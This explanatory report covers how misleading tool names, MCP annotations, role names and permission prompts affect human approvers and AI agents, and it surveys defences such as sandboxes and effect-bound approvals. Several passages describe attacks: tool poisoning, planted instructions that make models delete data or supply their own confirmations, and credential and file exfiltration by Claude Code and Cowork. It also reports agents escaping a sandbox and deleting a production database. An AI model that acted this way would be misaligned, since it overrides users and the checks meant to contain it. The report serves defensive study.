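# How misleading names and descriptions of tools and roles affect human approvers and AI models

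## Tool names, role names and permission prompts: how they work

A label is any short text from which a person or an AI model learns what a tool, role or app is for. For example, a cloud service offers a role named "Reader", an app requesting access to a mailbox shows a name and a logo, and a tool for an AI model comes with a name and a sentence or two about its purpose. People use labels to decide whether to grant access, and AI models use them to choose actions, often with no other information. The effective access, which is what the tool or role can actually do, depends on code and lists of permissions, and nothing guarantees that it matches the label.

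The problem is older than AI, but AI agents have made it more pressing. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, reading files and sending messages. The model chooses its actions partly by reading labels, and a person gives it permission to act after reading different, usually shorter labels.

### How a tool reaches a model

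A language model produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are pieces of ordinary code that another program runs at the model's request. Many AI applications find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, date its release to late 2024 and put the number of servers published since then in the thousands. A server, in MCP, is a program that offers tools. The client is the AI application that connects to the server and passes its tool descriptions to the model. (Strictly, Model Context Protocol calls the application a "host" and keeps "client" for the component inside it that holds the connection.)

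The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name such as `get_weather`, a description such as "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. These three items make up the tool description. The server may add a title for display to people. It may also add annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

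The client then merges the lists from all its servers and puts them into the model's context, the text available to the model when it answers. According to documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, its programming interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each input. The client sends the call to the right server, the server runs the code, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

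The model never reads the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this a "visibility gap" and note that MCP has no built-in way to check that a description is accurate, complete and up to date. The tool list can also change after the user has connected the server. The server may notify the client, which then fetches the new list, and the model works from descriptions the user may never have seen.

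In a large collection of tools, labels even determine which tools the model sees. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says that the definitions from a typical set-up of five servers take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before any work begins. To avoid loading them all, a search checks the tools' names, descriptions and inputs and loads only the few tools that match. The model may therefore never see a useful tool that has a poor description.

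The specification lets a model call tools on its own initiative. It recommends but does not require that a human be able to refuse a call and that the client show the inputs before sending them.

### What a role contains

A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person, a program or an AI agent. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, an assignment in Azure, the company's cloud platform, combines a recipient, the role's list of actions, and a scope, which is the set of resources where the role applies. The scope can be as small as one resource or as large as a group of subscriptions.

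The list of actions does the work. Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* gives the format of an entry as provider, resource type and action, so that `microsoft.web/sites/restart/Action` lets the holder restart a web app. An entry may contain a wildcard, an asterisk that matches many actions at once. The entry `*/read` grants the read actions for every resource type of every provider in Azure. A role can also subtract actions from a wildcard, and the effective permissions are what remains:

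*effective permissions = listed actions − excluded actions*

Azure's Contributor role lists its permitted actions as the wildcard `*` and excludes a few, most of which involve giving others access. The wildcard also covers actions that Azure will define later, when it adds new resource types, so an administrator who assigns Contributor today cannot see every action they are approving.

Two further rules make it hard to infer access from a role's name. First, Azure separates permissions for settings from permissions for stored data, so someone with the Reader role can view a storage account but by default cannot open the data inside it. Second, permissions from different roles add up, so a person can perform an action that one of their roles excludes if another grants it. Even an accurate role name can therefore give a wrong idea of what the role's holder can do.

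When a request arrives, Azure gathers the assignments that apply to the resource, looks for any explicit denial, and checks whether the requested action is in the lists. It does not check the role's name. Google Cloud also keeps a role's title, description and permissions separate, and uses the title to identify the role in its console. It updates the permissions of its predefined roles automatically, such as when it launches new features, so a role can gain permissions under the same title without any action by the customer.

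### Standing instructions, allow-rules and prompts

People who run an agent can configure it with written instructions or with permission rules, which look similar on the page. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, standing instructions such as "Never push directly to main" go into a text file named CLAUDE.md, which the model reads at the start of every session. Anthropic describes these instructions as context and "not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow them but isn't guaranteed to. An allow-rule is a setting that lets matching actions run without anyone's approval, and a deny-rule is a setting that blocks them. Claude Code applies these rules whatever the model decides.

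If no rule already decides a request, the agent's program may show a permission prompt, a dialog where a person can allow or refuse an action or a grant of access. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test`. The user can accept once, refuse, or accept and not be asked again for `npm test *`. The last option saves a rule that allows commands that start with `npm test` in future sessions in the same code repository.

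Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. Rules that people write by hand have no such safeguard. The rule `devbox run *` lets devbox run any command, including one that deletes files, although it looks like permission to use a single development program. Rules for MCP tools match on the tool's name. If a user allows every GitHub server tool whose name begins with `get_`, any such tool will run without a prompt, even if its code changes or deletes something.

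### The consent screen

When an app requests access to someone's account, the permission prompt is a consent screen. On Microsoft's consent screen for work accounts, the app's developer supplies the name and logo, and Microsoft doesn't validate that the developer owns them. A badge marks publishers who have verified their identity, and the screen shows "Unverified" for the rest. Below that, the screen lists the permissions. The service that exposes each permission writes the explanation of it and has less reason than the developer to make the request sound harmless, but the user has to click an arrow to see that explanation.

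Google displays an app's name on its consent screen only after verifying the app, according to its *Manage OAuth App Branding*. Microsoft lets an administrator consent for a whole organisation, whose members then do not see the consent screen unless the app needs new permissions.

### Label, access and behaviour

A tool's label, its effective access, and what it does on a given run are different things that are easy to confuse. A tool with permission to read an entire mailbox may open one message today and a thousand tomorrow under the same description. A year of harmless runs therefore does not show that a tool's access is narrow, and a tool with narrow access can still have a false description.

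The approver often sees a title or a single line, while the model gets the full description. Neither usually sees the code, and the approver may have no way to see it when the server runs on another company's machines.

In this invented example, a company wants an AI agent to answer questions about its monthly reports, which are a separate resource type in its cloud. A developer writes an MCP tool with the description "Reads monthly reports" and a single input, the name of the report. The tool runs under a role called "Reports Reader". The developer would have needed an afternoon to find the exact permission, so they gave the role a single permission, `*/read`, across the company's whole subscription. The code passes whatever name it receives to the cloud and returns the answer. It also sends a copy of every request to an outside analytics firm because someone once wanted usage figures.

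An administrator sees a role called "Reports Reader", assigns it to a tool, and concludes that the tool can read only the reports. Under Azure's rules, the tool can actually read the settings of every virtual machine, network and storage account in the subscription, and see who holds which role. It cannot open the files inside the storage accounts, which require a separate data permission.

The user sees a permission prompt showing the tool's title and the name of the March report, and chooses to always allow the tool. The saved rule allows the tool to run with any input, but the user thinks it only covers reading reports. A week later, the user asks why network costs have jumped. The model enters a network's name where a report's name should go, and the network's settings appear in the conversation without another prompt.

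The model has read more about the tool than either person, and it infers that a call only returns a report. So it has no reason for caution when the user asks for "Acquisition costs, March", a report on a purchase that the company has not announced. The request goes to the analytics firm, and the model cannot warn the user because the tool's description doesn't mention the transfer.

On nearly all other runs, the tool fetches a report as described, and everyone involved would find a log of what came back reassuring. A narrower role would have stopped the network lookup, but it would not have stopped the code from sending data to the analytics firm, because the role limits only what the tool can reach in the cloud.

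### False, incomplete and vague labels

Nobody in the example wrote anything untrue. "Reads monthly reports" is a correct statement with important omissions, and omission is only one of the ways in which a label can go wrong. Shi and colleagues give a formal test for tools. They count a description as inconsistent with the code when

*claimed function ≠ actual function*, or *actual effects ⊄ disclosed effects*.

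The description of a tool's function must match exactly what the tool does, so a description that promises too much fails the test, as does one that leaves something out. For side effects, the test counts only those the description doesn't disclose, so a developer who warns of an effect that never occurs still passes.

Their examples all start from a tool that searches local files by name. The description is false if the code deletes the named file, or if the description says the tool searches cloud storage and the code does not. It is incomplete if the code also searches the cloud, uploads the query to a remote server, or opens the searched folder to every user of the machine. "Process local files" would be vague because it fits searching, renaming, compressing and deleting equally well, so a model cannot judge from it whether a call is safe. Role names can also be false, incomplete or vague.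 "Contributor" is a vague name, though its description in Azure begins, accurately, with "Grants full access to manage all resources".

Any of these faults can be deliberate or accidental. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or may write a misleading description to make a tool look safer or more capable than it is. In tool poisoning, an attacker plants instructions or false claims in a description so that the model acts against its user. The motive doesn't change what happens on a given run, but it does affect the remedy, because pointing out the fault will usually get a careless author to correct the label but not a dishonest one.

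There are three main views on how to deal with misleading labels. One is to write clearer labels, so that people and models can make good decisions from them. Another is to limit what each tool and role can access, regardless of its label, so that believing a wrong label does less damage. The third is to replace the approver with an automatic reviewer, a model or classifier that allows or blocks each action as the agent attempts it.

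## The case for clearer labels

Administrators who assign roles, users who answer permission prompts and models that pick tools all need accurate information about what their choices will do. On this view, misleading labels fail to provide that information, and the remedy is to write short, accurate descriptions that use terms consistently. The same reasoning underlies the explanations shown when a phone app requests access to the camera or the user's location.

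The other two remedies also depend on labels. An administrator who wants to narrow a tool's access must first find out what the tool is for, and an automatic reviewer judging a call to a tool named `sync_records` needs information on whether syncing can delete anything. A developer can correct a label in a minute, and everyone who later uses the tool benefits. If labels use a fixed vocabulary, software can act on them too. A program can easily use a field that indicates whether a tool deletes things, but it can do little with the sentence "Tidies up your notes".

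### The four hints

MCP has had such a vocabulary since March 2025. It consists of four annotations, each a true-or-false hint about a tool. The definitions and defaults in the table come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, and the client behaviour comes from a March 2026 blog post by MCP's maintainers.

| Hint | Question it answers | What a client should assume if the hint is missing | What a client may do if the answer is yes |
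|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can the tool's changes destroy something, and not only add to it? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an unpredictable range of outside parties, as a web search does? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

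A tool that adds an entry to a calendar is neither read-only nor destructive. A tool that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, because a second identical call changes nothing. A tool that sends an email is not idempotent, so a client that retries after a lost connection may send the message twice. The open-world hint matters as much after a call as before it, because the tool's output may contain instructions that a stranger planted. What counts as "outside" for this hint depends on the setting, and may be anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine.

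Even these simple questions have hard cases. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which apply to tools listed in the ChatGPT directory, treat starting a job or adding work to a queue as a change, so a tool that does either is not read-only. Developers must not label a deletion non-destructive just because the user can undo it. A web search is read-only but still open-world. A tool confined to one private account may count as closed-world, even if another company hosts the account.

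None of MCP's four tool hints covers confidentiality. A tool that reads an entire mailbox changes nothing, so its developer can truthfully mark it read-only. GitHub and OpenAI found gaps in the hints when they used MCP in their own products, and have jointly proposed more annotations for trust and sensitivity.

### What a stranger's hint is worth

The protocol's developers disagreed from the start about whether hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought hints would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered how a client would use one "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant in the review, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The compromise was a rule that clients must distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, which leaves each client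 to decide how much weight to give a hint based on what is known about the server.

The cautious defaults make Hosmer's position hard to answer. A client that follows them already assumes the worst about a tool with no annotations, so a hint can only make it less careful, by causing it to skip a prompt or retry a call. A client should not relax its precautions because of a hint from an untrusted server. It could safely accept such a server's warning that a tool is destructive, but the defaults already assume this. The hints are therefore most useful where the client has some other reason to trust the server, for example because the same company runs both.

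Model Context Protocol's maintainers now distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed annotation is valuable only when it is true, they want it moved to a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the authorisation layer. A title passes this test because, by their account, the worst a false one can do is display a bad name. The read-only hint fits the test less well, because its main use is to let a client skip a confirmation, and the maintainers say this makes sense only if the client believes the hint.

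Suppose a user installs a notes server from a stranger's web page. One of its tools, `tidy_notes`, has `readOnlyHint` set to true, but its code deletes every note more than a year old. The user asks the model to organize the notes, and the model calls the tool.

A careful client that has no information about the server ignores the hint. It falls back on the defaults, treats the tool as destructive, and shows the user a permission prompt with the tool's name and inputs before it sends the call. The user can refuse, but the stranger who wrote the hint also wrote the name, so the user sees "Tidy notes" and may well allow the call. Even though the client asks for permission, it can't ensure that the user learns what the tool does.

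A careless client believes the hint and sends the call without asking, and the old notes are gone before the user has seen anything.

Many real clients are closer to the careless one. According to the maintainers, most take installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it and make no finer distinction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a setting, meant for developers, that gives ChatGPT full use of MCP tools. In this mode, ChatGPT respects the read-only hint and treats any tool without it as a write action, which needs confirmation by default. The documentation warns of malicious servers but makes no exception for unknown ones, so `tidy_notes` would run without a prompt.

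A directory can give clients a better reason to trust tool labels by checking them before it lists a tool. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and either a read-only or a destructive hint, because Claude uses the hints to decide which tools can run without confirmation. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write, even if its description explains the difference well, so the developer has to split it into tools that can each have an accurate hint. Anthropic tells developers that missing annotations account for 30% of rejections, more than any other fault.

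It is easier to check that a hint is present than that it is true. By default, Anthropic scans a new server automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. People run a functional test of each tool only if the server goes on to a "Verified" review, and even that test could miss a deletion that the author has hidden well.

### How often anyone uses the hints

Most tools in the best available sample lack the hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Such servers make up about 31% of the registry. Only 195 of the 400 started, and 1,626 of the 2,766 tools they offered (58.8%) had no annotations.

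The figure was lower, at 41.5%, in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, but popular servers are not always well labelled. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found annotations on only 325.

Afsar found that 72 servers in the random draw annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none, with no server in between. This suggests that annotation depends more on the author's habits, or on the software the author builds on, than on a judgement about each tool. A client following the defaults would also have to ask about every harmless tool on the 122 servers without annotations.

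*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of both servers and clients to find out whether clients ask the user before forwarding a call. The client can show a prompt before it forwards the call, or the server can send the client a question to put to the user, which is called elicitation in MCP. Elicitation works only if the client supports it, and the server cannot detect whether the client has already asked.

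For the server side, the researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They looked for destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified 366 candidate tools by the confirmation each server requires, and a third settled disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive. Two people independently labelled 60 of the 366 and put 58 in the same tier as the models.

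| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive hint | 70% |
| T1 | Attaches a destructive hint but does not ask | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the client can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
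| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two tiers together make up 90% of destructive tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The split between them is much less certain because the automatic search for candidates missed most destructive tools, and the researchers corrected for this by listing every tool in just 40 of the repositories.

On the client side, Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source programs, of which 25 were finished applications and 16 were development kits for building agents. By default, 32 of the 41, including all the development kits, had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Seven showed a prompt, and one, Qwen Code, let a classifier decide. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, took the destructive hint into account. The hint made no difference in 39 of the programs, because they showed a prompt either for every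 ordinary call or for none.

Servers and clients tend to rely on each other to confirm destructive calls with the user. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmations by default, reasoning that clients already guard against such calls. Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool requests confirmation from the user but runs without it if the client cannot relay the request. Several popular clients, including Cline and LibreChat, neither relay the request nor show a prompt of their own.

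The researchers then paired the destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval. An approval prompt came from the client in 31.9% of pairs and from the server in about 3%. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share without enforced approval to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations under default settings, not of actual calls. A pair counts as approved if a prompt appears, whether or not anyone reads it.

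Yao and colleagues also ran a live test with four development kits and five low-cost models. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. On a server whose only protection was a destructive hint, the models attempted the second deletion in 180 of 400 runs, and every attempt succeeded. Another version of the server refused to delete anything unless the call included `confirm=true`. The models supplied this confirmation themselves in 127 of 169 attempted deletions where the planted text had not mentioned it.

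Supporters of clearer labels can fairly reply that the hint failed here because no program acted on it. If every client prompted for any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, leaving only destructive tools whose annotations mark them as safe. The true remainder is probably higher, since counting the tools that the automatic search missed raises it to at least 10.6% when the development kits are included. If every client instead relayed the servers' questions, the unapproved share would fall only to 56.7%, because so few servers send any.

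Nearly all of that improvement would come from the cautious default and very little from the hints. A client that ignored annotations and prompted for everything would let no destructive call run without approval. Accurate hints can spare people unnecessary prompts, though. In the study, among tools that the automatic search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. If developers marked those tools correctly, most of the extra prompts would disappear. That would reduce approval fatigue, which might make people more careful with the prompts that remain.

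Tool annotations help people even less than they help clients. In March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### Descriptions with warnings

Longer labels can give more information than a yes or no, and some evidence suggests that models make fewer dangerous calls when a description warns them. In the sample of 1,856 tools, 65% of descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% contained any security guidance. Shi and colleagues also collected 53 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 43 of them, text from outside could reach a sensitive operation, such as a command or a database query, without adequate checks.

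One such tool had the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". The code checked little more than whether the web address was empty, so an attacker who could influence the model's instructions could make the tool fetch private pages from the server's own network. The description was accurate but incomplete, and it gave the model no reason to reject a private address.

The researchers built SpellSmith, a system that rewrites tool descriptions without changing the code. It adds information on the sensitive operation the tool can perform, the inputs an outsider might control, the likely kinds of attack, and the requests the model should reject. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools with real vulnerabilities. They also tried a self-check, in which the model reconsiders the user's intent and the proposed inputs around each call.

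| Warning in the description | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with self-check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning about this class of attack | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the vulnerability SpellSmith identified | 6.7% | 0.04% |

Rewording the tool descriptions alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from more than half to about one in fifteen. But a warning about the wrong vulnerability worked nearly as well as the one SpellSmith had chosen, and much better than a general warning. So most of the effect seems to come from telling the model in concrete terms that a tool is dangerous, with a smaller gain from naming the right danger. The self-check with the original descriptions also did better than any rewritten description without the self-check, which supports automatic review.

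GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may need the warnings less. All the prompts were malicious, so the success rates don't measure how many legitimate requests the model would refuse after reading such warnings. The experiment also assumed honest server authors. A dishonest one would leave out the warnings and could use the same space for tool poisoning. Anthropic tells developers to describe what a tool does and not to tell Claude how to behave. SpellSmith's advice on which requests to reject comes close to telling the model how to behave.

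When a tool's author is honest, warnings are useful mainly because repairs are slow. The fixes that Shi and colleagues examined changed 204 lines of code on average and came 37 days after disclosure, and 4 of the 41 left the tool exploitable. A better description could protect users in the meantime.

### Labels and enforcement

A label cannot restrict what a tool does. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accept this, and advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data to use network controls or a sandbox. They also accept that labels on individual tools do not show risks that arise from combining them. An email search may be harmless on its own, but it becomes dangerous if the agent also reads web pages that contain planted instructions and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and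 outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind using a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code.

Labels can be one input to a policy engine, a program that enforces fixed rules on each call, whatever the model has decided. A company could set a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has touched private data. To apply the rule, the engine has to identify which tools are open-world, and it can use the hint to do so. The maintainers argue that the hints need not be perfectly reliable if the engine compares them with other signals.

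That argument depends on the quality of the other signals. If a tool sends data to a stranger but its author labels it closed-world, the company's rule lets it through unless the engine has information the author did not supply, such as a record of network connections. A policy based on labels therefore suits an organisation that runs its own servers, writes its own labels, and worries mainly about honest mistakes or a model that an attacker has misled. It offers much less protection against a server from the open internet.

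Hints are also limited because each one describes a tool, not an individual call. A tool that can run any command may list files on one call and erase them on the next, so the only accurate annotation describes the worst case. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) group set up to study annotations is considering whether hints should be able to change between calls and whether the protocol needs a richer vocabulary or just a few well-defined terms. Companies that adopt MCP tend to ask for more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

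## The case for limiting access whatever the label says

If a tool cannot do harm, a misleading name matters little. The code behind `tidy_notes` may try to delete every old note, but it will fail if the tool runs without permission to delete files, whether or not anyone has noticed that the name is misleading. The same limit also protects against an honest developer's bug, a model that follows planted instructions, and a tool whose author changed the code after the user installed it.

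Supporters of limiting access expect people to approve requests they haven't read and models to believe false descriptions, so they try to keep the resulting damage small. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) recommends restricting an agent's environment first and steering the model second, because even a well-trained model sometimes makes mistakes.

An internal exercise in February 2026 supports this order. A researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The request came from the user, so a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft however innocent the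 prompt looked.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

This view rests on the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

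Two of their other principles also bear on labels. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has given a reason to allow it. Mistakes in such a system usually cause refusals, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of exclusions allows access that should have been refused and may go unnoticed for years. Azure's Contributor role takes the riskier approach, granting access with a wildcard and then listing a few exclusions. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access, and designers should be wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, such as a saved "always allow".

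*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story that gave a related problem its name. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) with permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

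A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Tymshare's compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use. Its code had been correct until someone gave it the extra permission. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Instead of a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had one.

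The "Reports Reader" tool in the earlier example was also a confused deputy. It accepted any name from the model and looked it up using its own broad role. AI agents are often in this position because they hold a company's permissions while reading text that strangers can write.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox applies least privilege to a running program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, in which the operating system lets commands change files in the project's folder but nowhere else. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved domains. Both limits also apply to any program that a command starts. If a command needs more access, the user gets a permission prompt.

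The two limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could read private keys and send them out. Without the file limit, it could alter the system, escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The agent runs mostly without prompts inside the sandbox, and Anthropic reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84%. The figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) cite it in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. They describe a trade-off between fatigue and security. Asking about every sensitive action gives strong protection in principle, but users stop reading the prompts. An "always allow" button reduces the prompts by giving the agent broader permissions. A sandbox can reduce them without broadening permissions, but only if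 someone has configured it correctly.

Configuration errors can be damaging. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, meaning one in live use by a business. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

Even a working sandbox can leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's servers because it cannot function without them. An attacker wrote a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the file was in the user's folder, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on its list of approved domains. An entry on such a list is a kind of label, and this one did not show that approving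 the domain also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic fixed the fault by making the proxy reject every key except the one issued for the session.

The limits also have to apply from the start. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run commands before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

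### Narrow permissions and approved plans

A custom role is the nearest equivalent to a sandbox for data in a cloud service. An administrator lists only the operations a task requires and assigns the role over the smallest set of resources that contains the data. For the reports tool, the list would have contained a single read action instead of `*/read`. Ready-made roles save this work but often allow much more than the task requires.

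*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that trimming permissions to fit a plan is not enough if another plan would need less access. For example, an agent checking whether a customer has paid could download the whole ledger or look up one invoice. The first plan does need the whole ledger, so a check for unnecessary permissions would find nothing wrong. The paper proposes that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions. If there is none, it can ask for a specific extension, which someone approves separately.

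A person can also approve the plan as a whole. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which a model writes out all the steps and a second component carries them out only after a reviewer has inspected them. If the agent has not opened any web pages or emails before planning, text planted in them cannot influence the plan.

The agent must then keep to the plan. *Soteria* (2026) describes software that enforces this by comparing each call with the current stage of a formally verified plan. In a worked cancellation example, the model tries to skip a required check. The software blocks the call and returns the actions available at that stage, and the model corrects itself.

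Approving a plan once can replace dozens of prompts, but it covers less detail. A step such as "Pay the plumber" does not specify the account or the amount.

### Approving one exact effect

Effect binding ties an approval to a specific effect, such as paying a particular amount to a particular payee. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes the idea from European rules for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and a change to either must invalidate the approval. The paper extends this to all the inputs of any consequential action by an agent. It adds that an approval protects the user only if a hijacked agent cannot produce it.

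Common permission prompts fail at least one of these tests. If the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, the agent writes the question and anyone who can post there can answer it. Sending the prompt to the user's phone protects the answer, but the user may still be reading the agent's description of the action. With trusted rendering, a component the agent cannot control builds the prompt from the call itself.

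The researchers built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up), in which every consequential call must pass through a gateway, a program on a separate machine. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber 240 dollars. ASU would handle the payment as follows.

1. The agent sends the gateway a call with the account number, the amount, the currency and a memo. It may add an explanation in its own words.
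2. The gateway converts the call to a standard form and computes its digest, a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the call changes. The agent's explanation is not part of the digest.
3. The gateway's policy can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. This is the first payment to the account, so it requires approval. The gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
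4. The user's phone loads an approval card directly from the gateway. The card shows the account, the amount and the other inputs, with the agent's explanation folded away and marked as untrusted.
5. The user approves, and a secret key on the phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a random number that the gateway uses only once. The gateway checks the signature.
6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment it stored in step 3.

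The rule that the gateway enforces is

*digest of the call that runs = digest of the call the user approved*

If the agent submits 2,400 dollars or a different account, the digests differ and the gateway refuses. It also refuses if the agent reuses an approval to be paid twice. The user can tick "allow similar" to permit later payments up to a limit, but only to the same account.

An approval can also become out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers an agent that sees an approval and acts on it after someone has revoked it. The paper proposes a single-use permit that expires and covers only the exact effect approved. The component that makes the change permanent uses up the permit in the same operation, so there is no gap between the check and the act.

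Even so, a user can approve the wrong payment. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the plumber's invoice, the card will accurately show the fraudster's account. A user who doesn't know the plumber's real account number may well approve the payment.

### How effect binding performed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues evaluated ASU in October 2026 without human participants. The approvers were language models or simple programs that simulated people, with error rates the researchers assumed. The results therefore give good evidence about the mechanism but none about how often people would catch an attack.

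In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully hijacked agent attacked nine designs, ranging from no approval to the full system. When an approval was tied only to a session or a run, the agent could change the inputs afterwards or reuse the approval, and both attacks succeeded every time. Neither attack ever succeeded against ASU. This result is unsurprising given the design, and it does not depend on an attentive approver.

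Attacks that mislead the approver are harder to stop. The researchers tested these with AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions. In 609 combinations of task and attack, the agent described the action the user expected while requesting the attacker's action. One simulated approver compared everything on the screen with the task, more carefully than any person would. Another accepted the agent's text as true whenever it was visible.

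| What the approver sees | Attack success rate, careful approver | Attack success rate, approver who believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Recipient and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The trusted card made a difference to an approver who went by the agent's words only after the researchers removed those words from the card. The remaining 3% for the careful approver came from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

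The team also tested 15 language models as approvers, on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted card. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss as requested but also sent a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

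With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. Still, a more detailed prompt gives an approver more reasons to object.

Some attacks got past the card. When the agent sent a flood of requests, it got an approval in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests, because the simulated approver sometimes made mistakes. Showing the card on a phone had no measurable benefit over showing it on the agent's own computer, but no attack in the tests tampered with that computer's display. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. The agent also tried only one technique in each scripted scenario, so an attacker who combined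 techniques might do better.

Many existing products lack effect binding. The team could measure it in eight agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Three bound the approval to the call, and one did so partly. In the other four, another program or user could change the call after it was approved. MCP's elicitation feature had a similar weakness. A server used identical text to request approval for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both went through after the user accepted. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit refused any action that had changed after approval.

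### Rules that users write in advance

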